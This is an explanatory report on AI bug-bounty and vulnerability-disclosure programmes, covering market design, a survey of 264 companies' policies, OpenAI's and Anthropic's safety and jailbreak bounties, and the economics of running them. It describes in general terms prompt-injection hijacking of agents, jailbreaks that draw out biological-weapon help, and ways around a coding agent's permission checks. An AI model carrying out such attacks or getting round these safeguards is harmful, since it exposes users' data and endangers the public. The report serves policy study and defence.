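# Participation in AI Vulnerability Disclosure and Bug-Bounty Programmes

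## How do AI bug bounties work, and what makes their market thick?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. The practice began in software security and has since been adopted by AI developers, some only for their websites and apps, others also for the behaviour of their models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on the safety, security or other effects of an AI system. This includes problems that have not yet harmed anyone. The paper uses the term "incident" for cases where harm or loss has occurred.

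A disclosure programme is a published channel for reporting flaws, with rules for using it but no payment. A bug-bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Both have a scope, meaning the products and types of flaw the developer will accept reports about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the policies of 264 AI companies and found that some offer only an email address and a few lines of text, which the paper classes separately as a security contact. Here, "researcher" means anyone who sends a report, whether a security professional, an academic or an amateur. Many developers hire a bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to host the programme and bring researchers to it, but Google and some other large companies run their programmes themselves.

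Payment for software bugs goes back at least to 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for faults in a test version of its web browser. In November 2010 Google published a policy with set rewards for reports about its public-facing products. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic study of bounties, uses this as its main example. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both began operating in 2012, as Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues note in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (2022). In 2021 Twitter extended the idea to an algorithm's behaviour, with a contest for the best demonstrations of bias in its image-cropping software. On 11 April 2023 OpenAI announced a bounty programme, run through Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). It covered conventional software faults but not the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT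 Vulnerabilities*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure* (2023) reported that model-safety issues were excluded because they were too complex to fix.

### The life of one report

Suppose a researcher discovers that a chatbot's "share this conversation" page lets one customer open another customer's private chats. By then the developer has listed the products that researchers may test, set a payment range for each level of seriousness, and chosen between a public programme, which anyone on the platform may join, and a private one, which admits only invited researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a division of control in which the developer sets scope and pay, while the platform sets the rules of participation, such as how many reports a newcomer may file or whether each report must include a working demonstration.

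The researcher then submits a report describing the problem and the steps to reproduce it. On Bugcrowd, the researcher also uses a published rating guide to assign the report a priority from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational). Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for AI flaws and found 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, which collects incidents involving any developer's AI. A long form speeds up the review but makes people less likely to fill it in.

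Reports then go through triage, the review that decides whether each one is valid, new and serious. On Bugcrowd, the platform's staff verify the report, check its priority and relevance, and screen it for duplicates before the developer's own team sees it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent at Google, where the company's security engineers rate each report for quality, severity and impact and pass any real problem to the product team concerned. Most reports reveal no such problem, though a single report can reveal several.

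The check for duplicates matters more to the researcher than any other step in the process. If someone else reported the same leak the day before, the second report usually earns no money, even though it is correct. Bugcrowd gives its author points, which improve the chance of an invitation to private programmes. A bounty is therefore a tournament, which researchers enter knowing little about who else is working on the same target.

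If nobody has reported the flaw before, the developer sets the reward. Google's published table gives only the maximum for each type of bug, and its reviewers adjust the sum based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. The developer's engineers then fix the leak, in this case with an ordinary code change. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to fix, and Piao and colleagues list as an open question whether models can be "patched" at all. Even locating the fault takes more information. A developer may need to know the model, its version, the mode it was running in and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. But most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ask only for the model's name.

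The last step is publication, which does not always happen. For conventional software, the vendor usually issues a security notice, and the vulnerability is added to CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities. There is no such standard practice for AI flaws. Nine of the 12 systems in *FLARE-AI* allow public disclosure, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's 2023 programme barred researchers from releasing their findings. When a flaw affects several companies' models, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to every affected developer and manage its publication. Without a coordinator, the researcher has to find and use each company's reporting channel.

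### Flaws in AI systems, and flaws found with AI

The leaking chat page is a security vulnerability because it lets someone break a security property, in this case the privacy of another customer's data. The page is part of an AI product, but a webmail service could have the same fault.

A model-safety flaw is a fault in what a model says or does that involves no ordinary security breach, such as access to someone's account or data. For example, a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safeguards, might get a chatbot to give practical help with a biological weapon. Developers treat reports of these flaws differently from reports of leaks. When OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks from the public programme and said it would occasionally run private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risk.

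Bugs that people find in ordinary software with AI tools are a separate category from flaws in AI systems. If a researcher uses a language model to find a genuine memory error in the source code of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, the flaw is in curl, not in an AI system. News about "AI bug bounties" often conflates the two. They overlap in practice because the same people can look for both and the same reviewers may have to read both. Oyama and colleagues recount that the curl project shut its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

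The line between security and model safety is less clear than the line around ordinary software, and prompt injection is hard to place. In this attack, someone plants text in a web page, an AI assistant reads it and follows it as an instruction, and the user's private email goes to the attacker. Piao and colleagues describe two views of such flaws. One is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules a model has inferred from data and fall outside older threat models. The other is that only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. OpenAI put this kind of attack in its safety programme, although the result is a leak. It requires the attack to succeed at least half the time, which makes sense only for a system whose responses vary between runs. Its security and safety teams may reroute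 reports to each other. The outcome view seems the better guide to how severe a flaw is, but the developer's label matters more for measuring participation because it determines whether anyone will accept the report.

### Thickness, congestion and safety

Market design is the branch of economics that studies the rules of marketplaces. In *What have we learned from market design?*, Alvin Roth (2008) drew three conditions for a working marketplace from his work on markets that had failed. It must be thick, meaning that a large enough proportion of potential participants come together ready to deal. It must overcome congestion, which arises when participants lack the time to consider enough possible deals to reach good ones. And it must be safe, meaning that participants do well by taking part straightforwardly and gain little by dealing outside the marketplace or gaming it.

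His main example is the American market for new doctors. In the first half of the twentieth century, hospitals competed for graduates by hiring earlier and earlier, until by 1945 some students were accepting posts almost two years before they finished medical school. Offers came at such scattered times that a student often had only one to consider, so the market was thin even though there was no shortage of hospitals or students. The medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date, which brought everyone to the market together and caused congestion. If a hospital's first choice took time to decide and then declined, its second choice would have gone elsewhere, so hospitals began to demand answers on the spot. A central clearinghouse solved this in the early 1950s by collecting ranked lists from both sides and computing all the matches at once. His example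 for safety comes from Britain, where several regions adopted clearinghouses whose algorithms could fail to match a doctor and an employer who preferred each other to their assigned partners. In Newcastle and Birmingham, it became common for such pairs to agree beforehand to list only each other.

Bounties differ from hiring because the researcher does the work before learning whether it will earn anything. Roth's conditions still apply, with some adjustment. For the market to be thick, researchers need developers who accept the kinds of flaws they know how to find, and developers need researchers who can find the flaws they care about. Ten thousand web security specialists do little for a programme about biological jailbreaks, and skilled jailbreakers have nowhere to submit their findings if every programme excludes jailbreaks.

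Congestion occurs at triage. Roth (2023), in *Market Design and Maintenance*, describes how electronic forms let medical students apply to many more hospitals but made applications no quicker or cheaper to evaluate properly. Each applicant then had reason to send still more, because everyone else was doing so. Language models have made bug reports easier to write, much as electronic forms made applications easier to send.

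A programme is safe for researchers if promptly reporting a flaw to the developer is a better choice for them than alternatives such as posting it on social media (as happens with many jailbreaks), selling it to a vulnerability broker, or saying nothing. A safe harbour, the developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within the rules, removes one reason to stay away. It does not reassure researchers who expect the developer to use their report and refuse to pay.

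A bounty platform is also a two-sided market. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, wrote that such platforms must "get both sides of the market on board". Each new programme on Bugcrowd gives researchers another place to earn money, and each capable new researcher makes the platform more useful to developers. This also makes a platform hard to start, since neither side has much reason to join before the other. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, added a stricter test, which is that the way the platform divides its charges between the two sides must matter, as well as the total it charges. Bounty platforms plausibly meet this test, because a researcher who has to stake a deposit on every report may leave even if the platform cuts developers' fees by the same amount.

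The mutual attraction between researchers and developers works across a platform but can fail within a single programme. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) point out in *Platform Openness* that each additional researcher in a programme competes for the same bounties, and that the added competition may deter the best researchers. The number of researchers on a platform can therefore be a poor guide to how many any one developer needs.

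### How to measure participation

No single number measures how thick the market is, and each of the usual measures has a flaw. For developers, the basic measure is the share that accept reports about AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 64 percent of the 264 companies they studied had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that have a channel but don't mention AI risks might accept a report of a prompt injection or close it as out of scope, and a researcher cannot tell which in advance.

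On the researchers' side, the usual measure is the number of active researchers per programme, meaning those who submitted at least one report in the period. It leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, so it understates the effort a programme attracts. It also counts a person who sent one worthless report the same as a leading specialist.

Valid reports are a better sign of useful work, but studies define "valid" differently. In their 2022 study of Bugcrowd, Zrahia and colleagues count every correct report within scope, including duplicates. Wang and colleagues count only distinct vulnerabilities at Google, so comparing the two totals would mean very little.

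The share of duplicates among valid reports indicates how crowded the researchers' side is, and it feeds directly into what they can expect to earn. The Bugcrowd study puts the relation this way:

expected pay for a valid report = average reward for a paid report × (paid reports ÷ valid reports)

In the spring of 2019, the average reward was $989 and about 36 percent of valid reports earned money, so the expected pay for a valid report was roughly $360. A year later, the pandemic had brought a wave of new researchers onto the platform, and by headcount alone the market was thicker than ever. But the average reward was $746 and only 16 percent of valid reports earned anything, so the expected pay fell to $122. Crowding caused more than half of that drop.

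Time to reply is the most direct measure of congestion. It needs a stated end point, since an automatic acknowledgement may arrive within minutes, a triage decision in weeks and a fix much later. Piao and colleagues review earlier research on bounty hunters, in which slow responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback are consistent complaints. Published policies are only a partial guide to response times because they give the developer's intended time, which may differ from the researcher's actual wait.

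## Which AI developers accept reports, and about what?

Any company with a security email address could in principle take a report about an AI flaw. In a paper for USENIX Security 2026, Piao and colleagues say they are the first to study systematically how many companies invite such reports.

Their results depend on which firms count as AI companies, a label many firms use loosely in marketing. The researchers started with product lists from the market-research company Gartner, covering nine AI categories from foundation models and coding assistants to data-science platforms. They kept companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities and left out consultancies and firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. They assigned each company with several products to its most central category, so a firm that sells both a foundation model and a coding assistant counts as a model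 provider. The final 264 companies include the largest vendors, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. A preliminary look at smaller vendors that use other companies' AI components suggested that their policies do not yet address AI flaws, so the survey probably overstates the industry's openness.

The team looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website to list its security contact), on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, on the company's own site, and through web searches. They found 168 policies, and found none for 96 companies. They acknowledge that they may have missed a few channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably miss them too.

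They then divided each policy into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal terms, and searched the policies for AI terms from published glossaries. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. Two authors separately labelled a random 100 of the 422 relevant passages and agreed well beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The first author labelled the rest.

### Who has a channel

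Of the 264 companies, 40 percent run a bug bounty, 16 percent run an unpaid disclosure programme, and 8 percent publish only a contact address. The other 36 percent have no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues compare the 64 percent that have some channel with the 72 percent of Fortune 100 companies that run bounties, according to a market report. The 40 percent that run bounties is the closer comparison, although Fortune 100 companies are much larger than most AI vendors.

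A researcher can infer little from a reporting channel about whether the company wants reports on AI. The paper classifies companies as proactive, silent or restrictive on that question.

The 46 proactive companies address AI flaws in their policies and offer some way to report them. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they are looking for. Skyscanner, the travel site, supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Another 29, among them Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists, usually with little explanation. The last eight send AI issues to a separate form or email address and pay nothing for them, so "proactive" seems a generous label for this group. At the time, it included OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub.

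The 115 silent companies have a policy or contact that does not mention AI flaws, but some accept reports of them anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has no AI terms in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Forty-nine of the silent companies use a bounty platform that has added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher can at least label a report as prompt injection.

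The restrictive profile's 103 companies consist of the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports in writing. Tripadvisor, for example, rules out attacks on its AI systems, and Nubank, a Brazilian bank, says its exclusion of language-model applications is temporary. (The counts do not quite add up, since the 46 proactive companies and these seven make 53, but the paper counts only 48 that mention AI flaws.) Explicit refusal is therefore rare. A much more common obstacle is that a company has no channel or has never addressed the question, which is true of 211 of the 264, or four in five.

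Companies that build models are more likely to have disclosure terms covering AI than companies that build on them. Among model providers, 48 percent mention AI flaws or include AI products in their scope, and only 8 percent lack a reporting channel. Piao and colleagues found that 17 percent of other vendors have AI disclosure terms. Data-science and machine-learning platforms are the least likely to have a channel, with 68 percent offering none. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these products harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot. That might explain why their makers feel less need for a channel, but someone who finds a flaw in a product without one still has no established way to report it.

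### Which flaws are in scope

The researchers also recorded each type of AI flaw that a policy explicitly accepts or excludes, 140 entries in all. The table below gives the counts for the main types. Model extraction means stealing a model or reconstructing it from its answers. Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

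| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Breach of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are a better guide than the percentages in the paper's text, which gives the acceptance rate for harmful output as both 45 and 42 percent, and for hallucination as both 17 and 14 percent. The counts are also small enough that three more companies accepting jailbreak reports would double the total.

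Companies tend to accept a flaw most readily when they can describe it as a breach of a familiar security property. No policy in the sample excludes reports about access to data or breaches of authorisation. Companies also protect their own assets. Google, for example, says it is interested in model extraction because a model's design and weights contain intellectual property. Companies are less likely to accept complaints about what a model says.

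Prompt injection falls in between because its consequences vary so much. An injected instruction might only change an assistant's tone, or it might make the assistant forward a customer's email to a stranger. One policy therefore accepts a flaw only when the model's output changes the state of a victim's account or data. Researchers can test whether a flaw meets this condition, and the rule avoids an argument over whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability.

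Many of the AI failures that reach the news involve flaws that companies exclude. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of companies accept reports about them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the database depends on press coverage and public submissions, so it will miss a data leak that a company fixes quietly. Even so, a member of the public who notices the kind of failure that newspapers report will usually find that no bounty covers it.

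### The reasons companies give

Companies that exclude AI flaws often say why. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five pointed to reports they could not reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw.

Google rejects jailbreak reports partly because a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. This reasoning holds when the output is a string of insults, which only that user sees. It fails when the output is usable help with a weapon, which can endanger people outside the session. The ordinary security test of whether one user can harm another user's account does not cover this risk.

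"Expected behaviour" is a weaker reason for excluding a problem unless the company says which behaviour it expects and why. Skyscanner treats some problems as acceptable behaviour for a language model. Amazon places hallucinations under responsible use of AI because it sees no clear security impact to verify. GitHub is more explicit about its reasoning. It accepts certain low risks to keep its product usable, so a researcher at least knows that the company has considered the flaw and does not plan to pay for it.

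The complaint about reproducibility reflects a real difficulty, which Meta raised in its policy. Some attacks work only sometimes, so a reviewer cannot tell from one failed attempt whether a report is false. Companies can manage this by stating how often an attack must succeed for a report to qualify, as OpenAI later did.

Only two companies said they could not fix the flaws, but this reason matters most to whether a bounty can work for model behaviour at all. A company normally pays for a bug, repairs it and does not have to pay for it again. If it cannot repair a jailbreak, someone may reword the jailbreak and claim another payment the next day. OpenAI made this argument in an older version of its Bugcrowd rules, where it said that model-safety issues are not discrete problems and often need substantial research. Google thinks a full fix for jailbreaks may not be feasible.

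Both companies may be right about a complete cure, but a bounty programme can be useful without one. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays for jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check for specified kinds of dangerous content. Anthropic can update these filters in response to a report even if the underlying model stays vulnerable to manipulation. It also limits its potential payouts by rewarding only techniques that work across many questions. The objection therefore seems more like an argument for narrow programmes than for having none.

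### What companies pay for AI flaws

Only 33 of the 264 companies (one in eight) run a bounty that accepts AI flaws and publishes what it pays for them.

Twenty of the 33 use the same severity levels and prices for AI flaws as for everything else. The other 13 set separate prices. Four of these pay less for AI flaws, perhaps because they consider such flaws less serious or easier to find. Nine pay more than they do for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, often because they class their AI products as core assets. But no company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeds its top reward for an ordinary one.

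Under a shared price list, the reward for reporting an AI flaw depends heavily on whether the severity scale fits such flaws. A leak of customer records through prompt injection is easy to rate on a scale designed for leaks. Biased output is harder to rate, and a company that has never considered the question may put it at the bottom. Four of the most supportive companies have written separate severity guides for AI. Microsoft's, for example, rates the severity of different flaws in machine-learning systems and defines an adversarial perturbation as an input that produces a consistent but highly unexpected output.

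### How the programmes have changed

Companies revise these policies often. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was an exclusion by Tripadvisor in December 2018. Asana, which makes project-management software, agreed to consider reports of prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Changes to what companies accept outnumbered changes to what they exclude by two to one.

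Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample put such attacks in scope until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

OpenAI has since made a larger change. Its older Bugcrowd rules marked a section on model issues with the warning "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." OpenAI listed jailbreaks, hallucinations and requests for malicious code as out of scope, and sent researchers to a feedback form instead. The wording suggests that many people had been sending such reports. An issue with a model's responses could earn money only if it also had a verifiable security impact on a product in scope, though OpenAI could reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

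### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, also on Bugcrowd, for harmful flaws that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme has three main categories:

- Risks from agents, meaning products such as a browser assistant that take actions for a user. These include prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent, and harmful actions by the agent itself. OpenAI also covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to email, files and other services.
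- Exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals protected details of the model's reasoning.
- Ways around the controls on accounts, such as those that block automated use or enforce a ban. If a flaw gives someone access to data or features beyond their permissions, it belongs in the older security bounty.

OpenAI considers other flaws case by case, looking for both a discrete remedy and a direct path to user harm. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every report must meet a similar test. It must concern a fault in the design or implementation of a live product that allows material harm and can be addressed through a clear set of steps. OpenAI will not pay for suggestions about general improvements, and researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims.

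OpenAI has therefore kept its old objection to model-safety reports but opened the programme to flaws to which that objection doesn't apply. If an agent follows instructions hidden in an email, OpenAI might restrict what the agent can do after reading untrusted text, or make it ask the user for confirmation before sending anything. The company has fewer such options when a user persuades a model to discuss a forbidden subject.

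The top reward of $7,500 in OpenAI's programme for abuse and safety risks is for severe, consistently reproducible flaws whose reports include clear recommendations for a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Requiring a recommended fix puts a burden on outside researchers, who can often show that an agent misbehaves without knowing how OpenAI built it, and may have no good basis for recommending one repair over another.

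#### The 50 percent rule

OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time, which makes reports much easier to check. If runs are independent and an attack succeeds half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it succeeds in one run out of 20, the reviewer would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance.

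Attackers can do harm without meeting OpenAI's reliability threshold, though. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing planted text, an attack with a 5 percent success rate would hijack about 500 of them, despite falling far short of the threshold. The rule is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it is a poor measure of danger when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat.

The announcement also doesn't specify the number of trials, which matters for attacks near the threshold. If reviewers run an attack with a true success rate of 60 percent ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed fewer than five times. A researcher could therefore measure the rate correctly and still lose the reward to an unlucky test. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing how many runs its reviewers make.

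#### Jailbreaks stay outside

OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks covers dangerous ones as well as the mild ones it gives as examples, such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that a search engine would easily find. OpenAI leaves dangerous jailbreaks to its private campaigns. One such campaign, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical safety. Researchers had to apply to take part.

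Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded two reports within a few days of its launch, at an average of $500. Two reports are too few to judge the programme by, but their average is close to the recent average of about $591 in the company's security bounty, which had by then rewarded 417 findings. The two programmes' maximum rewards differ much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported the security programme's new maximum in November.

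### Anthropic's separate programmes

Anthropic also separates security from model behaviour. Under its public bounty policy of May 2026, the company pays only for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email instead. Anthropic has closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sends researchers to the paid one.

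A report can be in scope and still have little chance of payment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around this check, but warns that it is already working on a broader fix and will probably close many of them as duplicates. A researcher who reads only the list of eligible products would miss this warning. For now, one of the more distinctively AI-related targets in the programme therefore offers a poor chance of payment.

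Anthropic runs a separate programme for jailbreaks, which is open all year to people it accepts. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's reviewers pay more the more detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round that offered up to $25,000.

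Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. The security bounty is less restrictive. Under it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to agree the timing with the company first. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep secret a working method for extracting biological-weapons information. That reason is weaker once the method no longer works, and the secrecy rule could deter academics, who need to publish.

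Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. At the same time, it proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. AI developers and governments have not yet agreed on one.

The table below sets out the two companies' programmes, using the latest terms from 2026 except for the GPT-5 campaign, which ran in 2025.

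| Programme | Channel | What it accepts | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | Public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | Agent hijacking and harmful agent actions, exposure of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty | OpenAI application | Universal jailbreaks on biological and chemical questions | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
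| Anthropic Bug Bounty | HackerOne | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Public | No maximum in the policy text |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | HackerOne | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | HackerOne | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Security researchers | Not known |

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay well for a serious biological jailbreak, with a maximum several times what OpenAI offers in its public safety programme. But they restrict who may look for one and when, which suits known specialists better than amateurs. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak by accident cannot simply submit it for a reward, although Anthropic considers applications on a rolling basis and might admit the finder afterwards.

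### Other large developers

The survey's evidence on other large developers runs only to August 2025. At that point, Google had a dedicated programme for abuse of its products, separate from its ordinary security bounties. Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other company in the sample, mostly to adjust how it evaluates and prices reports. Meta also invited AI reports and published factors that reduce a payment, such as whether it had intended people to be able to scrape the exposed material. Quinn wrote in 2026 that Google and Microsoft had expanded their programmes to cover AI and third-party open-source code that affects their cloud services.

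The survey gives much less information about Chinese developers. Huawei was among the silent companies, with a policy that did not address AI flaws. DeepSeek was also in the sample, but Piao and colleagues do not say which profile it fits. They do not discuss the programmes of xAI or the French developer Mistral.

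## What leads developers to open or narrow a programme?

A developer starts paying for rewards and staff time as soon as it opens a programme, but much of the return comes later, in breaches avoided. The best evidence on how companies weigh the two comes from ordinary software. *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, Walshe's Oxford doctoral thesis, compares the cost of a bounty with the cost of hiring and reports a survey of people who run programmes. Walshe contacted 950 organisations in 2021, received 39 complete responses and interviewed eight of the respondents. Because he was looking for organisations with programmes, the survey provides little evidence about companies that considered one and decided against it.

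### Bounties compared with hiring

Walshe divided each HackerOne programme's total payout by the programme's age and found an average of $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year. He estimated that hiring a London software engineer instead would cost $65,133 in the first year, based on an average salary then equivalent to $51,708 and a hiring cost of 10 to 17 weeks' pay. The average programme's yearly bounties therefore cost more than one extra engineer but less than two. They brought in 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical, at roughly $540 per valid report.

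These averages are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the daily cost runs from $126 to $334, so the true yearly average could be as high as $122,000 or as low as $46,000, which is well under the cost of employing one engineer. Individual programmes vary far more. Oath, a media company with over 31 web domains in scope, spent almost $1 million a year.

The comparison also omits costs on both sides. The bounty figure excludes the wages of the staff who read reports. It also excludes platform fees, because contracts usually keep them secret. If one report in four were valid and each report took two hours to check, getting 156 valid reports would require about 1,250 hours of review, or most of one person's working year. The engineer's figure leaves out equipment and employment taxes. An engineer can also prevent and repair flaws, whereas a bounty only finds them. Walshe himself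 warns that the comparison is of limited use without knowing how many vulnerabilities an engineer would find.

The thesis uses 2019 prices, and AI developers generally pay engineers much more than the London average of that year. Higher salaries make bounties cheaper relative to hiring, but AI developers also offer larger rewards. The thesis gives good reason to think that a bounty programme can cost about as much as a small addition to the security team, but it doesn't show that the programme is better value.

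Many operators valued bounties for giving them access to skills they could not easily hire. One said that outside researchers found "classes of bugs that pen testers don't look for" (penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems). Another recruited testers from people who had sent good reports. But a third called bounties "security theatre", meaning a public show of confidence.

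Respondents agreed on average that their programme was a good use of resources, scoring about 1 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who ran both a bounty and an unpaid disclosure programme averaged 1.5, against 0.7 for those with only an unpaid one. This may be because paying attracts better reports, or because companies that already trusted outside researchers were more willing to pay.

### The costs besides rewards

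The operators complained most about poor reports. One called the programme "a massive time sink for senior engineering time", and others described researchers who pasted the output of automated scanners into the form. The work is also hard to plan for. In the first five days after launch, programmes on HackerOne received reports at more than 12 times their long-term average rate, so a company's reviewers face their heaviest load when they have the least experience. Postmates, a delivery company, spent $26,124 on 75 vulnerabilities in its first week.

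The way bounties work leads to disputes over severity. Researchers earn more for more serious flaws and often can't see how much damage a flaw could do inside the company, so they tend to rate it too high. When the company lowers the rating, the researcher may complain in public. Operators feared this before they launched their programmes, and some later saw researchers publish vulnerabilities without their consent. Disagreements inside the company can make matters worse, because product teams may delay repairs to work on new features. One operator admitted that delays of several months on minor flaws had left researchers disillusioned.

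An AI programme needs more preparation than a conventional bug-bounty programme. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* guide recommends paying at least $5,000 for a critical report and freezing non-critical updates while researchers are testing. Its *AI Security Bounty Engagement Help Guide* also recommends providing an overview of the system's architecture, sample code and a dedicated email address that both security and development staff monitor. HackerOne sells such programmes, so it has an interest in generous rewards, but it has less reason to exaggerate the work involved. A freeze is tolerable for a few weeks but would be much harder to sustain in a programme that is open all year, which is one reason a developer might prefer short campaigns.

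#### When the repair costs more than the report

A developer deciding purely on its own interests would buy a report if

expected loss avoided > reward + cost of review + cost of repair

If a flaw has a 2 percent chance of leading to a breach that would cost the developer $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000. A $5,000 reward, a $1,000 review and a $2,000 code change total $8,000, so paying for the report and the fix is worthwhile. If the fix instead requires retraining a model at a cost of $100,000, the developer would do better to accept the risk. Retraining also requires new tests, since teaching a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it answers others. One of Walshe's respondents feared before launch that researchers "would find a problem that we could not fix", and that fear is realistic for model behaviour.

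The inequality also counts only the developer's losses. If someone uses a jailbreak to plan a crime, the victims bear most of the harm. The developer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, but its losses could be much smaller than theirs. This is probably as big a reason why so few companies pay for jailbreaks as the difficulty of fixing them. It also gives governments a reason to intervene that they don't have when a company exposes only its own assets.

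#### Hazardous findings

A report of a working biological jailbreak, with the model's answers attached as proof, could help an attacker who obtained it, and each reviewer or platform employee with access adds to the risk of a leak. The vetting and non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological jailbreaks therefore make sense, even though they keep out capable people.

Some reports may contain material that is illegal to possess. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the output as evidence may commit an offence, and sending it to a company spreads it further. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. A developer without a procedure for such reports has a strong incentive to keep the subject out of scope.

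### How companies narrow their programmes

The most common remedy among Walshe's respondents was to change the programme's policy. Some stopped paying for low-severity flaws, and one repeatedly excluded types of vulnerability it considered worthless. This saves money on rewards, but another operator found that a narrower scope hardly reduced the number of reports and only let staff reject them faster with a standard email. Excluding jailbreaks might therefore save less labour than expected for an AI developer overwhelmed by jailbreak reports.

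A few companies did the opposite. One began treating certain minor issues as proper vulnerabilities because fixing them was easier than repeatedly rejecting the same report. Three of the 16 organisations with only an unpaid programme sometimes paid researchers, but none advertised this, often because they wanted to avoid more reports. Published policies can therefore understate what a researcher might earn.

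Platform-run triage and private programmes also reduce the burden on staff, but smaller organisations may not be able to afford the fees.

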